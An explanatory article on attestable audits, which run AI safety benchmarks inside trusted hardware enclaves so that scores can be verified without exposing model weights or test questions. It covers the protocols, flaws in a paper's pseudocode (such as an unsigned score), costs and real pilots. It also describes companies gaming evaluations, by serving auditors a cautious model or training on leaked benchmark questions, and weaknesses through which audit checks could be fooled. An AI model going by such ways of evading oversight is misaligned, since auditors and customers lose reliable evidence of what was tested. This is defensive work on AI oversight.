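# Attestable Audits: running AI safety benchmarks inside trusted execution environments

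## Why are AI safety audits hard to verify, and what can trusted hardware add?

Attestable Audits is a method for testing an AI model's safety so that outsiders can check the result without seeing the model or the test. Christoph Schnabl, Daniel Hugenroth, Bill Marino and Alastair Beresford, computer scientists at the University of Cambridge, proposed it in June 2025 in the paper *Attestable Audits* and presented it at a workshop on technical AI governance at that year's ICML, a large machine-learning conference. A benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers) runs inside a protected area of a computer, and the hardware signs a statement identifying the model, the test and the score. Someone who uses the model later can check that it is the one that was tested.

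### Secrets on both sides

Suppose a company sells access to a chatbot, and an outside auditor has written 500 questions to find out whether the chatbot will help someone break into a computer network. The company won't hand over the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. They cost tens of millions of dollars or more to make, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The auditor won't hand over the questions either, because a company that has them can train its next version on them, and after that a good score means only that the model has seen the exam. (Questions about hacking may also be dangerous in themselves.)

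In practice the auditor usually concedes and sends the questions to the company's own servers, then collects the answers and publishes a score. She has only the company's word that nobody kept the questions.

The company's customers worry instead about whether the predictions they get are "actually coming from the original audited model" (*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, 2023). The company generally knows which requests come from an auditor, so it could answer those with a cautious version of the model and sell a less cautious, more useful one. Or it could test honestly and update the model a week later. Customers couldn't tell, because the chat window looks the same whichever model is running.

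*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) names and defines the conflict between company and auditor. The model owner M and the evaluator E each have a private set P, the things that party wants to hide, and a required set R, the things it needs from the other. A privacy problem exists if the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide (P_M ∩ R_E is not empty) or the owner needs something the evaluator wants to hide (P_E ∩ R_M is not empty). If both are true, the problem is mutual.

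A model owner who gives an evaluator access to a valuable model wants assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and protecting whatever access it has. The obvious way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work, but this exposes the benchmark questions to the owner.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that protecting the evaluator has received far too little attention. Some developers offer not to retain certain customers' data, but it is unclear whether evaluators get those terms or could confirm that the developer keeps to them. Evaluations are also voluntary, so a developer may withdraw if the evaluator asks for better protection. Most earlier research proposals also did little to protect the evaluator. One 2023 design, for example, had the model owner read and approve all the audit code before it ran. A later proof of concept by some of the same researchers used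 protected hardware to shield the evaluator, but it handled only benchmarks and exposed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

There is a reasonable case for involving a model's owner in an audit, since owners know their models best. Anthropic said after one outside audit that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept this, but answer that evaluators could get much of the same benefit from deeper access to the model, though they would have to rediscover a few things the owner already knew. That extra work seems worth doing to keep a safety test independent.

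"Attestable Audits" argues mostly from incentives, and the example of cheating it describes at length is Volkswagen's software, which recognised an emissions test and changed how the engine behaved. The way benchmark makers act is better evidence that the worry is real. When OpenAI's o3 model took the ARC-AGI reasoning test, it was tested only on a "semi-private" set of problems. The test's makers held back their fully private set because anything that passes through a company's servers might leak.

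### How a verifier uses the hardware

Trusted hardware provides a place to put both secrets where neither party can look. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. Cloud companies sell access to TEEs as "confidential computing", and a running instance is called an enclave. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains the usual mechanism: the processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, using a key that the hardware generates and no software can read. An operator who inspects the memory finds scrambled data but can still see the pattern of reads and writes.

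Encryption alone does little for the auditor in the example, because a program inside an enclave could still forward her questions to the company. Before she sends anything, she has to know which program the enclave is running, and she finds this out in steps.

She starts with a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. The test-running software is public, so she can read it (or rely on someone who has) and compute its fingerprint herself.

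As the enclave starts up, the hardware hashes each layer of software in turn and combines the result with the value already in a special register. The register's final value, called the measurement, is a record of everything that loaded.

Next she uses remote attestation to get the measurement from a machine owned by people she doesn't trust. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement, plus any data the enclave adds, using a key that a chain of certificates links to the chip's manufacturer. She checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate. Without the certificate chain, as Gloria Z points out, she would know only that some key had signed the statement. Then she compares the measurement with the value she worked out from the public software.

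If both checks pass, she encrypts her questions with the public key that the enclave added to its statement, then sends them. The company does the same with its weights. The private key needed to decrypt both exists only inside that enclave.

A customer may need to find the audit result months later, so the enclave publishes its signed statement to a transparency log. This is a public record that people can add to, but nobody can change or remove existing entries unnoticed, so a company can't secretly replace an old result with a better one.

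Trusted hardware shifts the auditor's and customer's trust from the AI company to the firm that designed the chip, and researchers have found several ways to attack such chips. The software matters just as much, because attestation confirms which program is running but doesn't stop that program from leaking data.

The idea is older than its use for large models, mostly because early TEEs had little memory. Those TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single running program, and developers had to write software specially for them. Newer ones, including AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. They run ordinary software with little change and can have room for a language model of several gigabytes. However, the protected area now includes the operating system, so there is more code to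 inspect. Nvidia has since added a confidential mode to its H100, a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind that runs most large models.

### The scheme the Cambridge group set out to build

The Cambridge paper takes up a problem from *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), which sketched a two-stage scheme for "verifiable audits". In the first stage, a developer loads its whole pipeline into a cluster of enclaves, including the model and the steps that prepare its input and process its output. An auditor studies the system there, then requests a certificate from the enclaves that identifies exactly that pipeline and is placed in a public registry. In the second stage, a customer using the service requests a certificate with each answer. If it matches the one in the registry, the answer came from the audited pipeline, because any change to the pipeline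 would produce a different certificate.

Reuel and colleagues acknowledged that developers change their systems all the time, probably more often than anyone audits them. A fingerprint can't be used to distinguish a harmless bug fix from a different model. Either change breaks the match, and the customer has an unaudited system again until somebody repeats the test.

Another obstacle was overhead. The scheme runs every evaluation and produces every later answer inside an enclave, and in 2024 its designers expected the overhead to limit it to a few critical systems. Hardly any customers will compare certificates by hand, so the result has to be shown to them as simply as a browser's warning about a website without a secure connection. The designers also did not know how well the scheme would protect the model's weights from an auditor who tried to steal them.

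That last worry is the owner's. The sketch does much less for an auditor who wants to keep her questions from the owner. Bucknall, who worked on both papers, complained about this gap a year later. Schnabl and colleagues fill it by encrypting the auditor's material, like the weights, before it enters the enclave. They also include the score in the signed statement. Their design has three protocols, for preparing a model, auditing it and answering users.

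*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that it would take one to four years before TEEs could be used to check that a deployed model matches the one that was tested. It left open whether existing AI chips were secure enough or new ones would be needed.

### Proof by mathematics instead

Zero-knowledge proofs are the main alternative to trusted hardware, and they don't require trusting the chip maker. They let one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works for an AI model. The company publishes a commitment to its weights θ, a fingerprint that binds it to those weights. It then runs the model on an input x to get an output y, and attaches a proof that the committed weights give y = f_θ(x). Anyone can check the proof without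 seeing θ.

The method requires turning the model's arithmetic into equations over whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. A language model consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. A technique called sumcheck lets a verifier test a claimed sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, each with a random challenge. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, and a false total almost certainly fails. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the prover's task is hard because AI chips are built for fast, low-precision arithmetic rather than the modular arithmetic the proof uses, and because the proof has to account for every intermediate value in the network.

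In principle this guarantee is stronger, because it rests on mathematical assumptions rather than on a manufacturer's keys, firmware and physical defences. It also isn't tied to particular chips. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that hardware attestation works only on certain GPUs, and not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

In 2024, Tobin South and colleagues proposed publishing evaluation results with proofs of this kind. Schnabl and colleagues set the approach aside as orders of magnitude slower than theirs, which was fair given proving speeds at the time. *DiFR* (2025) cites figures for zkLLM, a leading system of 2024, which took 986 seconds to commit to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model and another 803 seconds to prove a single pass through it. zkLLM used a 2,048-token prompt (a token is a word or part of one), so it proved about two and a half tokens a second.

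The gap has since narrowed a good deal. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic announced FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), FlashProve keeps the weights hidden and handles about 111 tokens a second on one H100, for a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Song puts the overhead at 71 to 93 times the time the model needs just to read the same text. Solberg's system, Sable, takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but it isn't zero-knowledge. Repeated proofs would eventually leak the weights, so it suits only models whose weights are already public.

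A factor of 70 or 90 matters a great deal for the customer, who wants a proof with every answer all day, but perhaps not much for the audit. At 111 tokens a second, 500 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 77 minutes on one GPU. By default, FlashProve proves only the single token that follows a passage, which is what a multiple-choice test needs.

The proof may also not cover the model that customers use. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary between machines, so FlashProve and Sable both prove the behaviour of an integer version of the model. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer version picks a different next token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A proved score therefore belongs to the integer version, and customers are using a similar but different model unless the company serves them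 that version too.

The auditor's questions are still exposed to the company, which needs them in readable form to run the computation and produce the proof. Bucknall and colleagues make this criticism of the 2024 proposal by South's group. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers a proof that a committed model reaches a claimed result on inputs the auditor chooses, taking about 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge to the paper's largest model. The auditor can reduce the problem by revealing her questions only after the company has committed to its weights, so that it can no longer train that model on them. The company can still train its next model on those questions, so the auditor has to write a new exam every time.

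## How does an attestable audit work?

Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals for their design:

- G1, model verifiability: the signed statement includes hashes of the model's weights and code, so a reader can tell which model took the test.
- G2, audit verifiability: the statement ties the result to one approved version of the test.
- G3, confidentiality: the company's weights and the auditor's questions both stay secret.
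- G4, transparency: anyone can look up the hashes of the enclave's software, the model and the test, and can repeat the steps that built the software.
- G5, statelessness: an enclave keeps nothing from one user's session that could leak into another's.
- G6, output verifiability: users can check that an answer came from the tested model.

The paper considers two adversaries. A1 controls the network and can read, change or forge any message. A2 has physical or privileged administrator access to the machine, and can copy its memory, roll a virtual machine back to an earlier state, or look for secrets in side channels, such as how long a calculation takes. The paper leaves out denial of service. An attacker who unplugs the machine can stop an audit but can't produce a false score that way.

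Everyone has to trust the hardware vendor, which for the prototype is Amazon Web Services (AWS), also the owner of the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several vendors' hardware so that people can choose which signature to believe. This makes it harder to pass off a false result, but it also puts the weights and questions in more places, and one broken enclave is enough to leak them.

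### Getting a secret into an enclave

The design has three protocols. PREPARE makes a smaller copy of a model, ATTESTABLEAUDIT tests it, and INFERENCE answers users' prompts. In each of them somebody has to send a secret to an enclave across a network that A1 may control. The sender first checks the enclave's signed statement, as the auditor did earlier, and takes the enclave's public key, pk, from it. The enclave keeps the matching private key, sk. Two steps follow:

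1. The sender uses pk to generate a random key, k, along with a locked copy of it, c, that only sk can open. (Cryptographers call this a key encapsulation mechanism, or KEM.)
2. The sender encrypts the secret with k and sends it together with c. The enclave opens c with sk to get k, and decrypts the secret.

To substitute a different public key, A1 would need the vendor's signature on a statement containing that key. If A1 alters the encrypted file, the encryption method detects the change and decryption fails.

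The measurement covers only the software that the enclave started with. The model weights and benchmark questions are loaded later, so the enclave's program has to hash them and pass the hashes to the hardware for signing. A malicious program could pass on false hashes, which is another reason to check the measurement.

*Cove*, a framework presented at ICML in 2026, offers reusable attested steps like these as an alternative to designing a new protocol for every kind of audit.

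### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the company from earlier has a chatbot whose weights hash to a71c. The auditor's program and her 500 questions together hash to d3f2. (These hashes are invented, and real ones are much longer.)

The chatbot is too big for the audit enclave, so the company begins with PREPARE. The company checks that an enclave is running the public conversion software, whose measurement is 11aa, and sends it the encrypted weights. The enclave decrypts them and makes a quantised copy of the model, which stores the weights at lower precision to use less memory. It hashes the copy to get 5e09, and the hardware signs a statement containing a71c and 5e09. The enclave then encrypts the copy with the same key k, returns it to the company, publishes the statement to the transparency log and shuts down.

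Without the PREPARE step, the company could train a small, unusually cautious model and present it to the auditor as a compressed version of its product. With PREPARE, anyone can read the conversion software and confirm that it only converts the model. Companies can skip this step if their full models fit in the enclave's memory. The prototype needed it because its full model did not fit.

ATTESTABLEAUDIT uses a new enclave, with measurement 22bb. The company and the auditor each check its attestation and use a key exchange to set up a separate key with it. The company sends the quantised model, and the auditor sends her program (the audit code, AC) and her questions (the audit data, AD). The enclave runs her program on the model inside a sandbox, which limits what the program can access.

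The enclave needs the sandbox because it runs code that at least one party hasn't seen, and that code might tamper with the enclave's record of what it loaded. The audit code is secret, and the code that runs the model may be too. If the model's design is public, its code can go in the enclave's public software, and only its weights need to be secret.

The sandbox outputs a single result, R, which in this case is that the chatbot refused to help in 488 of 500 cases. The hardware signs a statement containing 5e09, d3f2 and 488/500. The enclave publishes the signed statement and shuts down.

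This statement gives the customer only a hash of the test the model took. Imamura (2026) notes in *Attestable Audit* that a software hash identifies a file but doesn't guarantee what the file does. (Despite the similar name, his system is separate from the Cambridge one and is for auditing closed source code.) In the Cambridge scheme, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand, so the customer depends on the regulator to confirm that d3f2 is the hash of a real safety test.

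INFERENCE starts a third enclave, with measurement 33cc. The enclave downloads the two statements from the log, generates its keys, and gets an attestation covering its public key and both statements. The company then sends its full model, and the enclave hashes it and gets the expected a71c. If the company had retrained the model since the audit, the hash would be different and the enclave would shut down before any customer used the model.

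The customer sends an encrypted prompt to the enclave, which runs the model in a sandbox. The hardware signs a statement containing a71c, the prompt, the answer and 488/500. The enclave encrypts the answer and the signed statement for the customer. It doesn't publish them, since they contain his conversation, but he can show them to a regulator if a properly tested model shouldn't have given that answer. The enclave then shuts down, and the next session starts in a fresh one with its memory wiped.

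These are the statements the hardware has signed by the end, apart from the ones used for exchanging keys:

| Protocol | Measurement | Signed contents | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREPARE | 11aa | Full model a71c, quantised model 5e09 | Public log |
| ATTESTABLEAUDIT | 22bb | Quantised model 5e09, test d3f2, score 488/500 | Public log |
| INFERENCE | 33cc | Full model a71c, prompt, answer, score 488/500 | The customer |

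### What the user checks

The customer's software would do the checking for him, most of it before he sends a prompt:

1. Check the vendor's signature on the inference enclave's attestation, and check that its measurement is 33cc.
2. Check the signatures on the two earlier statements, check that their measurements are 11aa and 22bb, and confirm that both statements are in the log.
3. Follow the hashes. PREPARE links a71c to 5e09, and the audit statement has to contain 5e09 as well. If it contains any other hash, the auditor tested a different model.
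4. Confirm with the regulator that d3f2 is the approved test, and decide whether 488 out of 500 is good enough.
5. Encrypt the prompt with the enclave's public key and send it.
6. When the answer arrives, check the signature and measurement on its statement. The statement should contain a71c, the prompt he typed, the answer he received and the score from the log.

At step 1 the customer can't see which model the enclave will run, because the enclave attests to its key before the company sends the model. He relies on the public inference software to reject the wrong model. In the last step he receives a signed hash of the model that produced his answer.

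The form of the measurement depends on the hardware. On AWS, it is a set of values called platform configuration registers (PCRs). According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, PCR0 covers the whole software image, PCR1 the operating system's kernel and start-up files, and PCR2 the application. An enclave started in debug mode reports only zeroes, and a verifier should reject it.

AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* tells verifiers to check that every certificate in the chain behind a signature is valid on the current date. This works for a running enclave, but an audit statement may be months old, and its certificates may have expired. The customer's software would have to check that they were valid on the date of the audit instead. AWS includes a timestamp in the signed statement, and a dated log entry would help confirm it.

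AWS also limits each field for extra data to 1,024 bytes. INFERENCE as published signs the entire prompt and answer, which would exceed the limit if they ran to a few paragraphs. An implementation on AWS would have to sign hashes of long texts instead, and the customer's software would hash its own copies to compare. The two earlier statements would need the same treatment because they are too long to include whole with their certificates attached.

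### Mistakes in the published pseudocode

The example above follows the paper's prose. The appendix also gives the protocols as pseudocode (Algorithms 1 to 3), but several lines are wrong. Schnabl and colleagues posted the paper on 30 June 2025 and haven't revised it since.

The worst mistake is in line 17 of Algorithm 2, the audit itself:

ATTEST({h_Mq, h_AC+AD})

This signs the hash of the quantised model and the hash of the test, but not the score, R, which the enclave publishes separately two lines later. If a programmer implemented this literally, the hardware would certify only that model 5e09 took test d3f2. The company could put a false score, such as "499 out of 500", beside the genuine signature, and nobody could prove it false. INFERENCE would have no signed score to read, and could copy the false one into the statement for every answer.

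Writing ATTEST({h_Mq, h_AC+AD, R}) would fix the formula and match the prose. Imamura's own protocol handles this correctly because the hardware signs a hash of a record that includes the verdict, and the verifier recomputes that hash.

Line 11 of the same algorithm uses c₁, the company's locked key, instead of c₂, the auditor's. If implemented as written, the enclave would recover the company's key a second time and fail to decrypt the auditor's files. The mistake is harmless in practice because the first trial run would expose it.

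Line 14 of Algorithm 1 has a more dangerous error. It encrypts the quantised model with c when it should use k. Because c has already been sent openly over the network, anyone who recorded it could decrypt the model. The program might still run without an error message, because c and k are both 32 bytes long in common versions of the algorithms the prototype uses.

Algorithm 3 has a smaller gap. In line 10 the enclave compares the model's hash with "A.MODEL_HASH", but the attestation A has no such field, only the public key and the earlier PREPARE and audit statements. For a full model, the enclave should use the full model's hash from the PREPARE statement and check that the quantised model's hash is the same in both statements. For a quantised model, it can use the hash in the audit statement. The listing also doesn't show the enclave checking the signatures on those statements, so the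 customer shouldn't skip step 2.

Algorithm 2 runs the audit code before hashing the model and test, which is a questionable order. This makes no difference if the sandbox works, but audit code that escapes it could change the files before the enclave hashes them. Hashing the files on arrival would be safer and require no extra computation.

Schnabl and colleagues also deliberately left out replay prevention and key rotation, though they note that a real system needs both. Replay prevention stops an attacker from passing off an old but genuine message as a new one. Usually, the verifier sends a random number, called a nonce, that the enclave must include in its signed statement, and AWS provides a field for it. Key rotation is the regular replacement of keys so that a stolen one soon becomes useless.

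### From a measurement to readable source code

These checks all compare measurements with known values, such as 22bb for the audit software. But 22bb is the hash of a compiled image, a file of machine instructions that is very hard to read. The auditor wants to know that the image came from the source code she has inspected.

She could compile the source code herself and see whether she gets 22bb, since AWS's build tool prints the measurements of each image it builds. Schnabl and colleagues intend to publish their image and build scripts so that anyone can do this. However, compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different files, because compilers insert the time of day or process files in a different order, and any difference changes the hash. Removing these differences to get what developers call a reproducible build takes a lot of work. The Debian project, which produces a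 widely used version of Linux, took twelve years to reach its first fully reproducible image.

Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, offer another way to do it. Two of them, Hugenroth and Beresford, also worked on Attestable Audits, and the idea is much the same with a compiler in place of a benchmark:

1. A fresh enclave starts from a public image that contains the compiler and a small supervising program.
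2. The supervisor opens a sandbox, which downloads the source code and build instructions and reports their hash. The supervisor accepts this hash only once, before the build begins.
3. The build runs in the sandbox. From this point on the supervisor treats everything in there as untrustworthy.
4. The sandbox reports the hash of the finished file. The supervisor doesn't need to trust this one, because whoever downloads the file will hash it and compare.
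5. The hardware signs a statement containing the supervisor's measurement, the source hash and the hash of the finished file, and the statement goes into a public log.

The auditor can now look up the statement for the audit software and check that its source hash matches the code she read and that the finished file is the image she has. She can then compute the measurement, 22bb, from that image without compiling anything.

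Fixing the source hash before the build starts is important because build scripts can run any command. The hardware's measurement records the enclave's state at start-up and does not protect against harmful code that runs inside it later. The audit enclave has the same weakness when it runs the auditor's program, which is a good reason to hash her files first.

The approach would have helped in the SolarWinds attack of 2020, when intruders altered a company's software on its build server but left the source code untouched, so reading the source would not have revealed the change. Its overhead is also fairly low. In tests by Hugenroth and colleagues, enclaves took about 42 seconds to start, and building eleven projects then took 14% longer than on an ordinary server, or 62% longer with a stricter sandbox.

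They also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. Assuming the enclave hardware works, Tamarin found attacks only when the verifier skipped the checks. Schnabl and colleagues didn't publish a similar analysis for audits. It would have been worth doing, since a model built from their pseudocode could have exposed the unsigned score.

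Imamura extends the method to software whose source code and compiled image are both secret. One enclave certifies that source code with a certain hash produces a program with a certain measurement. Another certifies the audit results for source code with that hash. Without ever seeing the code, the verifier checks that the two certificates contain the same source hash and the same hash of the build settings. She then checks that the program now running has the certified measurement.

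The builder is also compiled software with a measurement, though, so she has to ask where that came from too. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first builder image reproducible, from as little code as possible, but they didn't do this for their prototype. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a build system with a reproducible builder image, which users can rebuild from public source code to compare its measurement with the published one. Arko and Asad work for Confidential.ai, the company that develops Kettle. The comparison doesn't require trusting the company, but it does depend on the compiler the user rebuilds the image with and on somebody having read the source code carefully.

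## What has been built, and what does it cost?

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves and ran three well-known benchmarks on it. The prototype works, but it generates fewer than two tokens a second, slower than most people talk. The enclave has no GPU, so the model runs entirely on a CPU.

### The 2025 prototype

The test model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Memory was short, so the researchers used a 4-bit quantised copy in place of the 16-bit original. They gave it 500 prompts from each benchmark:

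- MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The score is the share of right answers.
- XSum has news articles to summarise. The score is how close the model's summary comes in meaning to a reference summary, with 1 for a perfect match.
- ToxicChat has messages that people sent to a chatbot, including some attempts to trick it into abusive replies. The score is the share of answers that a separate classifier labels toxic, so lower is better.

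For comparison, they ran the same prompts on ordinary cloud machines without an enclave, and on an Nvidia L40S GPU with the 16-bit version of the model.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
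| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| ToxicChat toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The three processor runs differ by up to four points on MMLU, but 500 questions are too few to show whether the difference is real. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1−p)/n). For p near 0.5 and n = 500, this is about 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 4.4 points either way. For the enclave's score of 51.4%, that range is 47% to 56%, which includes the other two scores. There is no reason to expect a real difference, since the same model does the same calculations in all three runs. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the variation to randomness in how the model picks its words.

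The GPU's lead is harder to interpret. The paper's text gives the enclave run a score of 51.4%, or 57.4% excluding answers the scoring program couldn't read. It gives the GPU run two scores, 54.6% and 58.9%. The sentence is garbled, but 58.9% probably also excludes unreadable answers. If so, the table compares two different kinds of score. The GPU's lead would be 3.2 points with unreadable answers included and 1.5 points without them, both within the sampling error.

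The researchers also compared 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit copies of the model outside the enclave. On MMLU, excluding unreadable answers, the 4-bit copy scored 56.2% and the 8-bit copy 57.5%. The 2-bit copy did worse, mostly because it gave invalid answers more often. Summary similarity was 0.443 at 2 bits, 0.488 at 4 and 0.49 at 8. Going from 8 bits to 4 therefore lowered scores only slightly on these two tests.

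"Attestable Audits" reports 10 toxic answers in 500 at 2 bits, 12 at 4 bits and 11 at 8 bits, and suggests that heavy quantisation may have little effect on toxicity. These counts are too small to show that. Twelve in 500 is compatible with a true rate from about 1.4% to 4.1%, so one copy could give toxic answers twice as often as another and this test could easily miss it. That is a problem for the scheme, because it allows a quantised copy to be tested in place of the full model, and safety tests are often about rare failures.

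### The headline cost is too low

Running the prototype in an enclave costs $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the price of GPU inference ($0.12) and 2.2 times the price on a CPU without an enclave ($2.61). In their introduction and conclusion, Schnabl and colleagues give the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure is for a CPU without an enclave. Their results section correctly applies it to CPUs in general.

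Most of that last factor comes from having to rent a bigger machine. The host system needs some of the computer's cores and memory, so a four-core enclave ran on an eight-core machine at twice the price. The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%, from 2.04 tokens a second to 1.84.

Suppose the auditor wants 5,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, or five million tokens. At 1.84 tokens a second, the enclave needs about 31 days and costs $290. The GPU finishes in 7 hours for $6. Few audits would be abandoned over $290, but a month is a long time to wait if the company updates its model every few weeks. The auditor could split the questions among 31 enclaves and finish in a day for about the same money, but she would then have to combine 31 signed partial scores.

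These figures exclude the time needed to copy the model into the enclave, which is up to two minutes. This hardly matters for a long audit, but the INFERENCE protocol starts a fresh enclave for every session, so customers would have to wait for the model to load unless the company kept some enclaves ready.

### Moving to GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected the overhead of a production version to be as low as 5 times on GPUs with a confidential mode. Later measurements on such GPUs are well below that, but they aren't all of the same quantity.

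Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built *PAL\*M*, a system that signs statements about how a model was trained, tested or used. It runs on an Intel processor with TDX and an Nvidia H100. They report an overhead below 11% for common operations. However, their baseline is the same machine with its protections already on, so the figure covers only hashing files and signing statements. They also divide the extra time by the new total instead of the original time, which makes the percentages smaller.

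Attestable Audits reports a test of the 8-billion-parameter Llama on all 57 MMLU subjects, which is close to what an attestable audit would do. When the questions fitted in protected memory, the test took 7.73 minutes without the signed statement and 7.93 minutes with it. When the system had to read and hash questions from disk during the run, the time rose from 7.80 to 8.78 minutes, or nearly 13%.

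A single customer prompt took 14.5 seconds without attestation and 43.3 seconds with it, mainly because the system first hashes the whole 15-gigabyte model. A session of 50 prompts needs only one hash, and its total time rose from 227 seconds to 256. A provider would want to hash the model once and keep it loaded for many questions, which is hard to reconcile with wiping the enclave after every customer.

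Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, tested how much the confidential mode itself slows a model. They ran the same size of Llama model on an H200, a newer Nvidia GPU, with the protections off and then on. The protections lengthened the wait between tokens by 74% with one request at a time and by 35% with 64 requests at once. The protected processor and the GPU have to encrypt and decrypt the data they exchange, and larger batches probably spread that overhead over more work. An auditor can send questions in large batches, so the slowdown should be near the lower figure. Even at 74%, the five-million-token test would take about 12 hours on a GPU instead of 7.

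Pilot organisers often quote a figure below 5%, from a 2023 Nvidia blog post. The Llama measurements suggest that this is too optimistic, at least for small models, although nobody has to wait a month any more.

Frontier models need many GPUs, and in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues noted that confidential computing didn't support more than one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) repeated this, but relied on an older paper, which also mentioned that Nvidia had suggested adding support in its next generation of chips. The single-GPU limit may well be out of date. The published audits don't show whether it still applies, because they have all used a single GPU.

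### Pilots with real organisations

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for working with other people's private data, has supplied the software for the best-known pilots. The first, with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, took place in 2024, before the Cambridge paper. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes it. The pilot was a rehearsal in which GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret model and five rows of a public biology dataset for the institute's secret questions. The enclave was an H100 with an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud.

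With everyone on one call, it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write the evaluation, approve it and get the result. Moving the files, running the model and returning the output took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reading the code and agreeing to it.

The second pilot used real secrets. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test a Gemini Flash Lite model in an enclave. One tester was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. It used prompts on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed.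 Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the method in a joint technical report by the partners. In outline:

1. One party starts an enclave in the cloud. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Each party requests an attestation, with a nonce, and checks it. The measurement covers everything from the firmware up to the application.
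3. Each party uploads its secret files and its code.
4. Each party reads and approves the other's code. Nothing runs until both have agreed.
5. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they chose beforehand.

Step 4 is the main departure from the Cambridge design, which runs secret code in a sandbox. A party may instead black out the sensitive parts of its code, and a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave. The idea is that a company's secret is how it combines thousands of ordinary operations, and an evaluator doesn't need to see the combination if she knows that every operation is harmless.

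The pilot didn't fully manage this. The team judged that running Gemini with only open-source components would take too much work, so some code was neither inspected nor on the agreed list, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its measurement, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

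Google's role in the attestation is the most serious of these gaps. Trask and colleagues describe an enclave as safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, but here the cloud company also owned the model. AVERI had to rely partly on Google for the assurance that Google couldn't read its questions. This still protects the questions better than sending them to Google in plain text.

The partners published no score for Gemini. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI decrypted and graded the answers itself, then gave Google a confidential report. Because people graded the answers outside the enclave, the hardware could not sign a score. The pilot kept both sides' secrets but did not produce a public, signed result, which is the aim of the Cambridge scheme.

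The work by Trask and colleagues also isn't based on "Attestable Audits". They trace it to the 2024 rehearsal and don't cite the paper. "Attestable Audits" does cite a 2023 OpenMined blog post, but criticises the approach described there as lacking generality and reproducibility.

*Cove* is closer in substance to the Cambridge paper, although its abstract doesn't mention that paper either. It provides building blocks for confidential benchmarks, answers with evidence of the model's tested capabilities, and checks in which two parties verify each other's models. The open-source version runs on Intel TDX, and its developers have demonstrated the benchmark case from start to finish.

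In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work on evaluations where the model, data or benchmark has to stay confidential. The findings are meant to inform voluntary standards, and the agreement does not commit any company to a test.

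### Attested answers for customers

None of these pilots lets customers verify which model they are using. Someone using Gemini can't tell from Google's test whether the model answering them is the one AVERI examined, and no major provider is known to send an audit result with its answers.

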